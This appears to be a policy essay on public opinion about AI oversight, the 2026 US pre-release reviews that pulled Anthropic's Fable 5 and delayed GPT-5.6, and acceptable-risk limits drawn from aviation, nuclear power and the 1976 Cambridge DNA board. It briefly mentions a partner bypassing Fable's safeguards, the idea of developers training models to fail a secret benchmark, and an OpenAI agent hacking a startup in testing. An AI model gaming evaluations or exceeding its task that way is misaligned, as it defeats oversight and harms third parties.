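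People can also hold an opinion without caring much about it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when a September 2026 poll asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about, AI came last of 13, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). A politician who ignored the 77% might therefore lose few votes. AI did become an important issue in the midterm elections, but Claims Journal attributes that largely to data centres and jobs, and voters who are angry about their electricity bills haven't necessarily thought about model reviews.

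Opinion on testing has been fairly stable so far, with support for the government test of decision-making programs falling by only two points between 2024 and 2025. Support for particular institutions may be less stable, because it can depend on who is in power. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to the testing that the Trump administration was already arranging with companies (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more favourable to a drug-style review (76% to 64%). Some of the difference may be partisan, with each group picturing different people in charge.

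### A request for expert control?

Polls show little sign that people want to vote on decisions about AI or have elected politicians make them, as they presumably would if they wanted the public to control AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 11% of voters thought the president should regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults in which eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Yet 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

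When pollsters include independent experts among the choices, people tend to prefer them to politicians and companies. Much of the support for government approval may therefore come from people who want someone competent, with no financial stake in the developer, to check a model and be able to block its release. Independent experts can't block a release by themselves, so people who want them to have that power need a government to grant it.

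The September poll that Gold reported is the main evidence on the other side. Voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But the poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who had become a target of the AI industry. Few people would side with the billionaires, and voters might have chosen independent scientists over the public if the poll had offered them. Similarly, the 49% who gave the government the final say in Verasight's survey had only companies as an alternative.

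Independent experts may be popular partly because no one has had to follow their decisions yet. Respondents don't know who the experts would be, who would appoint them, or what they would do if a useful model failed one test out of fifty. A panel would face opposition if it delayed a popular product or if an unpopular president had appointed its members. AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, so the choice of members is especially important, but none of these polls shows how the public would want a government to choose them.

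A poll majority doesn't have the authority of an elected legislature. Respondents answer each question separately, don't have to make their answers consistent, and can't revise the proposal before giving an opinion. These polls also asked only Americans, although people everywhere would bear the risk from an American model. The polls give Congress good reason to think voters would accept mandatory review, and very little reason to think voters want to leave safety to the companies. They are much less helpful on how strict the reviewers should be, because pollsters have mostly asked who should check the models and have rarely asked how much risk to allow, except in surveys on whether AI should be as safe as aviation.

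## What happened when the US government began reviewing models before release?

In June 2026, the same month that several of those polls were taken, the US government forced two frontier models off the market and asked a company to hold back a third. Congress had passed no law stating how dangerous a model must be before officials may do this, and the administration published no standard of its own.

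### The June order

Anthropic had already restricted a model voluntarily in April, when it announced that an early version of Mythos was unusually good at hacking and shared it only with selected partners, about 150 organisations according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, who began drafting an executive order. Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reports that this draft made a 90-day review mandatory, while a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the review was voluntary in the draft too and only its length later changed.

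The order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark tests AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers and officials choose those partners together.

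The NSA's capability threshold is narrow because it doesn't cover biological weapons or any other danger outside computing. It also determines only which models the government would like to examine. The order contains no rule about what officials should do if the examination goes badly, or how much danger would justify keeping a model from the public.

Trump included a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. But agencies keep every power that other laws give them, as a later clause confirms. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

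### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

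The two sides described the danger differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a workaround.

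Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal basis plausible on its face, and noted that nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable, because the user receives answers but not the model itself, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training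 their own models on its answers. But its rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the underlying code from it.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because approval would have let officials keep companies off the list.

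The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

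The voluntary framework was ready by early August, after these decisions. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. They said the reviews would, at least for now, exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Only participating companies would see the details. Officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework, Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who may read it.

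### How a voluntary scheme can work as a licence

The June order doesn't require companies to get permission, as a licensing system would, but a company that refuses a request has to consider what else officials might do. If a sudden worldwide ban would cost it ten times as much as a short, planned delay, accepting the delay is cheaper whenever refusing carries more than a one-in-ten chance of a ban. One earlier ban is enough to create this pressure, even if officials threaten no one.

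If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request and lost two models for almost three weeks. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and agreed to it. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and it described the preview as the best route to a wide release. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news", and the company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

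Critics on the left and right have concluded that the US government has in effect created a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step did this but that the steps did so together. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more cautious in June, warning clients only that the voluntary steps could harden into expectations.

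The reviews arguably did not amount to licensing. Anthropic released Fable without waiting for permission, and Commerce acted afterwards, under a different law from the one people usually mean when they discuss licensing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. Fable 5 was publicly available again within three weeks, and OpenAI had the go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 within two. The reviews also have gaps that a licensing system would not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, so the government may miss a dangerous model altogether.

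Just Security also objects on legal grounds that the president could not create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may accept a bad agreement even if it has a strong case. Anthropic complied with an order it considered unjustified and negotiated an end to it. A firm called Legion Legaltech did sue on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

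"Licence" describes what happened with GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI had the model ready, officials asked it to wait, and it released the model widely once they agreed. It is much harder to judge whether the word also fits the August framework, because outsiders can't read the rules and wouldn't necessarily hear about a company that quietly refused.

### Which kind of authority was this?

Trump had democratic authority as an elected president, while the NSA analysts' authority was technocratic. A president relying on specialists to judge hacking tools may seem close to the usual compromise, in which the public's representatives set a limit and experts decide whether each model meets it.

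The administration's approach was closer to the reverse of that compromise. Trump left the general threshold to the intelligence specialists, while political appointees made the decisions about particular models. In June there was no threshold to apply, because the benchmark wasn't due until August. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Fable ban arbitrary because it followed a report from one company rather than a formal test against an agreed standard.

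Elections give voters some control over a president, but only over decisions they know about. Anyone who lost access to Fable knew about the ban and could hold it against him. If the NSA had set the threshold for review so high that a dangerous model escaped it, voters would probably have learned of the mistake only after an attack. Legislators did not know much more than voters did. Five Democratic senators had to write to the White House to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

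The NSA is also a strange choice for a neutral expert. It has no shares in an AI company, which is an advantage over a developer's own testers. But three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking tool may have reason to judge its release on grounds other than public safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error.

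The review process was mostly an exercise of executive power. The president was elected, but voters had no stated limit by which to judge how the president used that power. The process also lacked the independent checking that makes people trust an aviation regulator. Many poll respondents seemed to have that kind of checking in mind when they asked for experts.

### What does secrecy protect?

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them, or block those tasks and little else, to keep a dangerous model below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials worry about and which they cannot yet test for. If any tests used unpatched software flaws, publishing them would help attackers directly.

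These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the threshold. A hostile state would learn almost nothing if a government announced that it reviews any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. The reasons apply least to the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and who gets early access. Trump's order makes only the benchmarking process secret. It doesn't require officials to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes, but it doesn't forbid them to either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that officials have also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carry out the order.

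Because of this secrecy, nobody outside can detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back a model competing with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but there are some grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

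The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a vindictive motive, because it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Without a published standard, though, outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials treated the two companies fairly.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that these are mainly large companies, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the rules. A small developer can't plan a launch around rules it has never seen. Secrecy may also reduce safety, because companies that know little about the reviews are less likely to volunteer for them.

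The dispute over Fable was partly about acceptable risk, and the public could have followed it without seeing any secret tests. Anthropic thinks no developer can make safeguards impossible to get round, so it aimed to make workarounds narrow or very expensive. It argued that this brought Fable's risk down to about that of models already on sale. Officials evidently thought one workaround was serious enough to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic answered that if the government treated every company this way, new releases would more or less stop. Some voters might welcome that. Voters could discuss how serious a known weakness must be before a model comes off the market, and experts could then work out how serious this one was.

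### Remedies

In its statement on the ban, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. OpenAI also wanted a repeatable process to replace case-by-case requests.

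The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. A judge could decide whether Commerce had the authority to act, but judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the government about national security, and they would have little basis for a ruling if the law contained no standard. Congress could overturn a restriction that was lawful but unwise, but such attempts would rarely succeed because they would normally need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Having restrictions expire after a month unless Congress renewed them would be a much stronger check, but a dangerous model could return to the market if Congress was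 slow.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more modest change that would keep the tests secret. Research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations, and officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The plan would probably catch some technical errors and make it harder to pick partners for political reasons. But the research centres depend on government funding, so they are less independent of the Pentagon than of AI companies.

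Several bills address parts of the problem:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act.** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing. Yona (2026), in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, explains that it would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to put new duties on companies with frontier models.
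- **The FRONTIER Act.** This House bill also has support from both parties. The Center for American Progress regards it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the framework it wants.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act.** It would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment.
- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.** This is still a discussion draft, and covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.
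- **The Remote Access Security Act.** The House passed it in January. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

The last of these would give the executive more power, because it would remove much of the legal doubt about the Fable ban without setting a standard for when a ban is justified. The House thought such a bill was necessary, which also suggests that existing law may not have covered Fable.

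Congress could pass a law with every protection the critics want and still not say how much risk is too much. Amodei's proposal, for instance, would let the government block models that present "unacceptable risks", but leaves open what makes a risk unacceptable. If Congress used the same words, officials would still choose the limit, though they would have to do so more openly. To set the limit itself, Congress would need some idea of how much risk the public will accept.

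## How much AI risk would the public accept?

Pollsters have rarely asked people to compare AI with a danger whose size is known. University of Queensland researchers did so in their 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Michael Noetel, a psychologist and the survey's lead author, puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year.

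That would be an extremely strict limit on AI, but it's unclear how many respondents meant it that way. Noetel's article doesn't give the question's wording or the possible answers, so readers can't tell whether respondents saw the figure of one in 30 million. Someone who hears "aviation standards" may think of inspectors, licensed pilots and crash investigations rather than a death rate. "AI systems" is also a broad term that includes spam filters, which few people would insist on making as safe as airlines.

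### From 150 deaths to 600,000

According to Noetel, expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by these figures gives 600,000 and 4.5 million deaths a year. The lower total is about 1,640 deaths a day, which is why Noetel compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, at roughly 330 people per aircraft.

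These figures are averages over catastrophes that will probably never happen. The forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. If the lower multiple is based on the 2% forecast, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, because 2% of 2.25 billion is 45 million. Noetel describes this as the risk that Australians "currently face", but the forecasts cover the rest of the century, and much of the danger may come from models that don't exist yet.

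The aviation figure is a little low. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 244 deaths on board in 2024, 394 in 2025 and an average of 198 a year from 2021 to 2025, according to Avionews. Using that average lowers the multiple from 4,000 to about 3,000. The yearly count also depends on a few crashes. Two of them caused over 77% of the deaths in 2025, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. But with millions of flights a year, a regulator can still work out a meaningful rate.

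The forecasts are a bigger source of doubt, since experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that a well-known survey of 2,778 AI researchers may have been biased towards alarm. But the aviation standard is so strict that most of this disagreement doesn't affect whether AI meets it. If a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 4,000 times too high, an acceptable chance is one in 200,000. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.1% would still find AI 200 times too dangerous. To conclude that AI was as safe as flying, she would have to be almost certain that no catastrophe was coming, and it is hard to see what evidence could make her that certain about a new technology.

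### Passengers and bystanders

The multiple of 4,000 compares total deaths. Comparing the risk to each person gives smaller multiples. Among eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a yearly risk of about one in 13,000 per person. That is more than 2,000 times the risk of a single flight, but about 225 times the yearly risk from flying for someone who takes ten flights a year.

None of these ratios accounts for consent. Someone who accepts a one in 30 million risk on a flight to see her family might want a much lower risk from a product she doesn't use. Flying is also an odd standard for something that could kill billions at once, because even the worst air crash kills hundreds.

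### What people would trade

Unlike most polls on government approval, other questions in the Queensland survey mentioned benefits or delay. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, but some or all of the other half might have. If the catastrophe is as deadly as the forecasts seem to imply, a 1% risk is about 2,000 times the aviation standard. If everyone in the other half did accept it, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also accept a risk thousands of times larger in return for these benefits.

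Those two answers are compatible if people expect airline-level safety from ordinary products but would make an exception for something extraordinary. But then the 94% doesn't establish a fixed limit, and the public's limit seems to depend on what AI offers, as Fischhoff and colleagues argued about risk in general.

80% of respondents would support holding back advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Many adults would not live to see the benefits after 50 years, so those who supported that delay either cared a lot about later generations or did not expect to miss much. A 0.5% risk would still be about 1,000 times the aviation standard, so these answers show that people would wait for a large improvement in safety, but not how long they would wait for AI to become as safe as flying. The question also presented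 the reduction in risk as certain. People might be less patient if it were uncertain, or if the delay kept a particular drug from a sick relative.

### Watching what people do

Some researchers distrust survey answers and look at behaviour instead. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits, measured in money. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between the two by trial and error, and that existing risks therefore show what people will accept. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

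If Starr was right, Australians who want AI to be only as safe as flying are asking for too little safety, because people choose to fly but would not choose to be exposed to an AI catastrophe. His cube rule would allow more risk if AI turns out to be enormously useful, but applying it to a technology that might end civilisation would be a large extrapolation from hunting and electricity.

Starr's critics doubted that existing risks are acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly and found that respondents thought many everyday activities and technologies were too dangerous. But they would tolerate more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, so Starr was partly right.

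People's behaviour is an especially poor guide to whether they accept catastrophic AI risk. Nobody can escape that risk by giving up chatbots, so continuing to use them is almost no evidence that a person accepts the risk.

Self-driving cars provide better evidence, because people can compare them with a familiar danger. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people demanded that automated cars be substantially safer than human drivers. So the Queensland respondents were not unusual in demanding that a machine be safer than a person. But people's values don't fully explain this demand. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't impress them, and at least some of them must be wrong about their driving. Others are angrier when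 a machine kills someone than when a person does, which is harder to call a mistake.

### How Britain and the United States chose a number

Governments have already set limits on nuclear power, which many people fear. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but that the public had too little information to understand it. HSE (1988) responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992.

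HSE set the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at one in 10,000 a year, or one in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, and treated one in a million as broadly acceptable. A minister told the House of Lords that HSE's document was "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, 1988). Individuals and organisations sent in comments, which were published in January 1989 (Hansard, 1989). The public could therefore criticise the limits before the revision, but only after officials had drafted them.

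The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reports that HSE compared its limit with the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. This comparison resembles Starr's reasoning, although people benefit more obviously from roads than from living near a reactor.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consulted the public earlier and for longer. According to its *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC sponsored two public workshops in 1981, then collected comments and held four public meetings in 1982. In the NRC's *Comments on NUREG-0880* (2024), one commenter rejected any attempt by the agency to define acceptable risk. The commission tested its draft goals for two years and adopted the final version in 1986.

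The goals start from a principle that anyone can understand, that nuclear power should add no significant risk to a person's life and health. The NRC turned this into two limits. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most one in two million. For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The commissioners made the final choice, but a citizen could dispute the 0.1% without knowing anything about reactors.

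Engineers can check such limits by calculation. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, this sequence damages the reactor core about once in a million years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of, then estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would reach. To make the job easier, American regulators also set limits on how often the accident itself may happen. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives these as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radiation. France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter.

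Britain relies less on the numbers. Even when a risk is below the upper limit, the operator has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately. For a new reactor design, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the calculated risks with HSE's numerical targets, but treats meeting those targets as only part of the safety case. The Independent reported that HSE could not estimate the risks of Britain's older nuclear stations, which were already running.

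### The same limits applied to everyone

The table compares these limits with the AI forecasts, by imagining that all eight billion people bear each risk.

| Limit or estimate | Yearly risk of death per person | Deaths a year among eight billion people |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI, higher multiple in the Queensland article | 1 in 1,800 | 4,500,000 |
| British upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| AI, lower multiple in the Queensland article | 1 in 13,000 | 600,000 |
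| British limit for new stations | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| American accident goal, if other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Aviation deaths in the Queensland article | 1 in 53,000,000 | 150 |

The lower AI estimate is 4,000 times the aviation figure, yet it falls just inside the British upper limit. A minister who promised that AI would be "as safe as nuclear power" could choose a standard that AI already meets on some forecasts. That would badly misuse the British limit, which protects individuals near a plant. Regulators never meant it to let one technology kill 800,000 people a year. The American limit on core damage is a better model for AI, since it restricts how often the accident itself may happen. A public limit could state the highest acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe in a given period and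 define how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

### Why the calculation is harder for AI

A valve manufacturer can test thousands of valves, and a reactor keeps much the same design for decades. But a frontier model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and its developer may replace it within months. Harm can also come from attackers, who search for the weakest safeguard and can tell others once they find it. One trick may defeat several safeguards together, which undermines the multiplication in the reactor example. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes to check an estimate against.

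Testers could check whether AI meets a set risk limit in some narrower uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public first decide on an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk use, such as sorting emergency patients or avoiding collisions. Standards bodies would then turn that rate into a technical requirement that a system must meet before deployment. If the public allowed one failure in 10,000, a system would need to handle about 30,000 representative cases without failure to give 95% confidence that it met the limit. A hospital network could collect that many cases. But the paper compares this public deliberation to the expert consensus behind aviation's limit of one in a billion, which is a weak precedent for asking the public. The Australians who wanted AI to meet aviation standards were therefore endorsing a level of safety that experts had largely worked out.

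Testing whole cases doesn't work for a catastrophe, because nobody can run 30,000 worlds and count the disasters. Waiting for actual catastrophes to provide the data would be worse. Behrens and Özcan point out that several industries got risk limits only after a conspicuous accident. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

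### What a limit could do anyway

Even a risk limit that nobody can check precisely would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. If AI developers had the same duty, a company that could not estimate its model's risk would have a reason to wait. Today, the lack of a good estimate mostly makes it harder for people outside the company to object.

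If there were a limit, some risks would also be too high by the developers' own estimates. Noetel writes that AI researchers and company chief executives put the risk of catastrophe at between 2% and 25%. If the public set a limit of 1%, an executive who put the risk at 10% could hardly claim to be within it. But these estimates cover the whole industry, so regulators would still have to divide the limit among companies and models. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds can encourage artificially low estimates, which is a good reason to have someone outside the companies make the official one.

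A government could start with a limit that only guides decisions, as Koessler and colleagues advise for now. The American safety goals were never regulations, but the NRC used them to develop guidelines for when existing plants needed safety improvements. An AI regulator could similarly use a public goal to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, and tighten the rules as estimates improve.

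Answers to the Queensland survey range from airline safety to a possible 1% chance of catastrophe, so the survey doesn't give a single number for such a goal. Respondents would first need to learn that those two limits differ by a factor of about 2,000, hear how much each would delay AI's benefits, and have a chance to change their minds.

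## Can ordinary citizens reach sound judgements on a technical risk?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a group of residents several months to study a risk that Nobel laureates disagreed about. Harvard wanted a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism into another. Biologists usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and cause a new disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, had just issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory.

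### The Cambridge board

The argument began at two noisy public hearings. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The local news site Cambridge Day reports that people asked the scientists whether there was zero risk, and disliked being answered with probabilities. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. It also called for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazard.

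The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members himself. Sullivan (1976) told the council that he had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also considered a panel of scientists, but the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find any who understood the subject and had not taken a side.

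He appointed nine residents, none of whom did biological research. They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. Park and Thacher (1977) reported in *Dealing With Experts* that the first chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The board was not a cross-section of the city. One voting member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that another, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned against letting scientists regulate the research themselves. So the case shows what capable outsiders can do, which may be more than randomly chosen residents could.

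The City of Cambridge (1976) asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from Harvard and MIT. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The board made a strict choice about inductive risk. Scheffler writes that its members saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

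The board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules of its own. Every P3 experiment would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Laboratories would also have to train their staff, test the altered organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and check whether any were living in workers' intestines.

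Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a total ban instead, but that it failed. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the board's rules by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also prohibited any experiment that needed stronger containment than a P3 laboratory with the weakened strain. It set a fine of $200 a day and created a permanent committee to review proposals and visit laboratories.

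### Was the board right?

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's report in Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson's one reservation was that the weakened strain was more than a P3 laboratory needed, since it would make even P4 experiments safe. Daniel Hayes, by then the chairman, replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher." The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. Meselson and Hayes seem to have agreed about what the strain did but disagreed about how large the safety margin should be, which is the sort of question a lay board is entitled to answer.

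Fifty years later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis anywhere from recombinant DNA research. The city's committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance, then the strictest in the country, unexpectedly made the city a good place for the industry. Scheffler agrees that companies came to value local rules, which made the public's reaction more predictable. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled sewer water and answered pointed questions from officials. Biogen stayed in Cambridge and broke ground on a new headquarters there in 2025.

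This good outcome is weaker evidence of sound judgement than it seems. By the summer of 1977, many molecular biologists were saying publicly that the early warnings had been exaggerated. If the research was close to harmless, a board that approved everything without hearing a witness would have had the same safety record, and some of the precautions achieved nothing. The board did avoid a ban, which would have been a damaging mistake.

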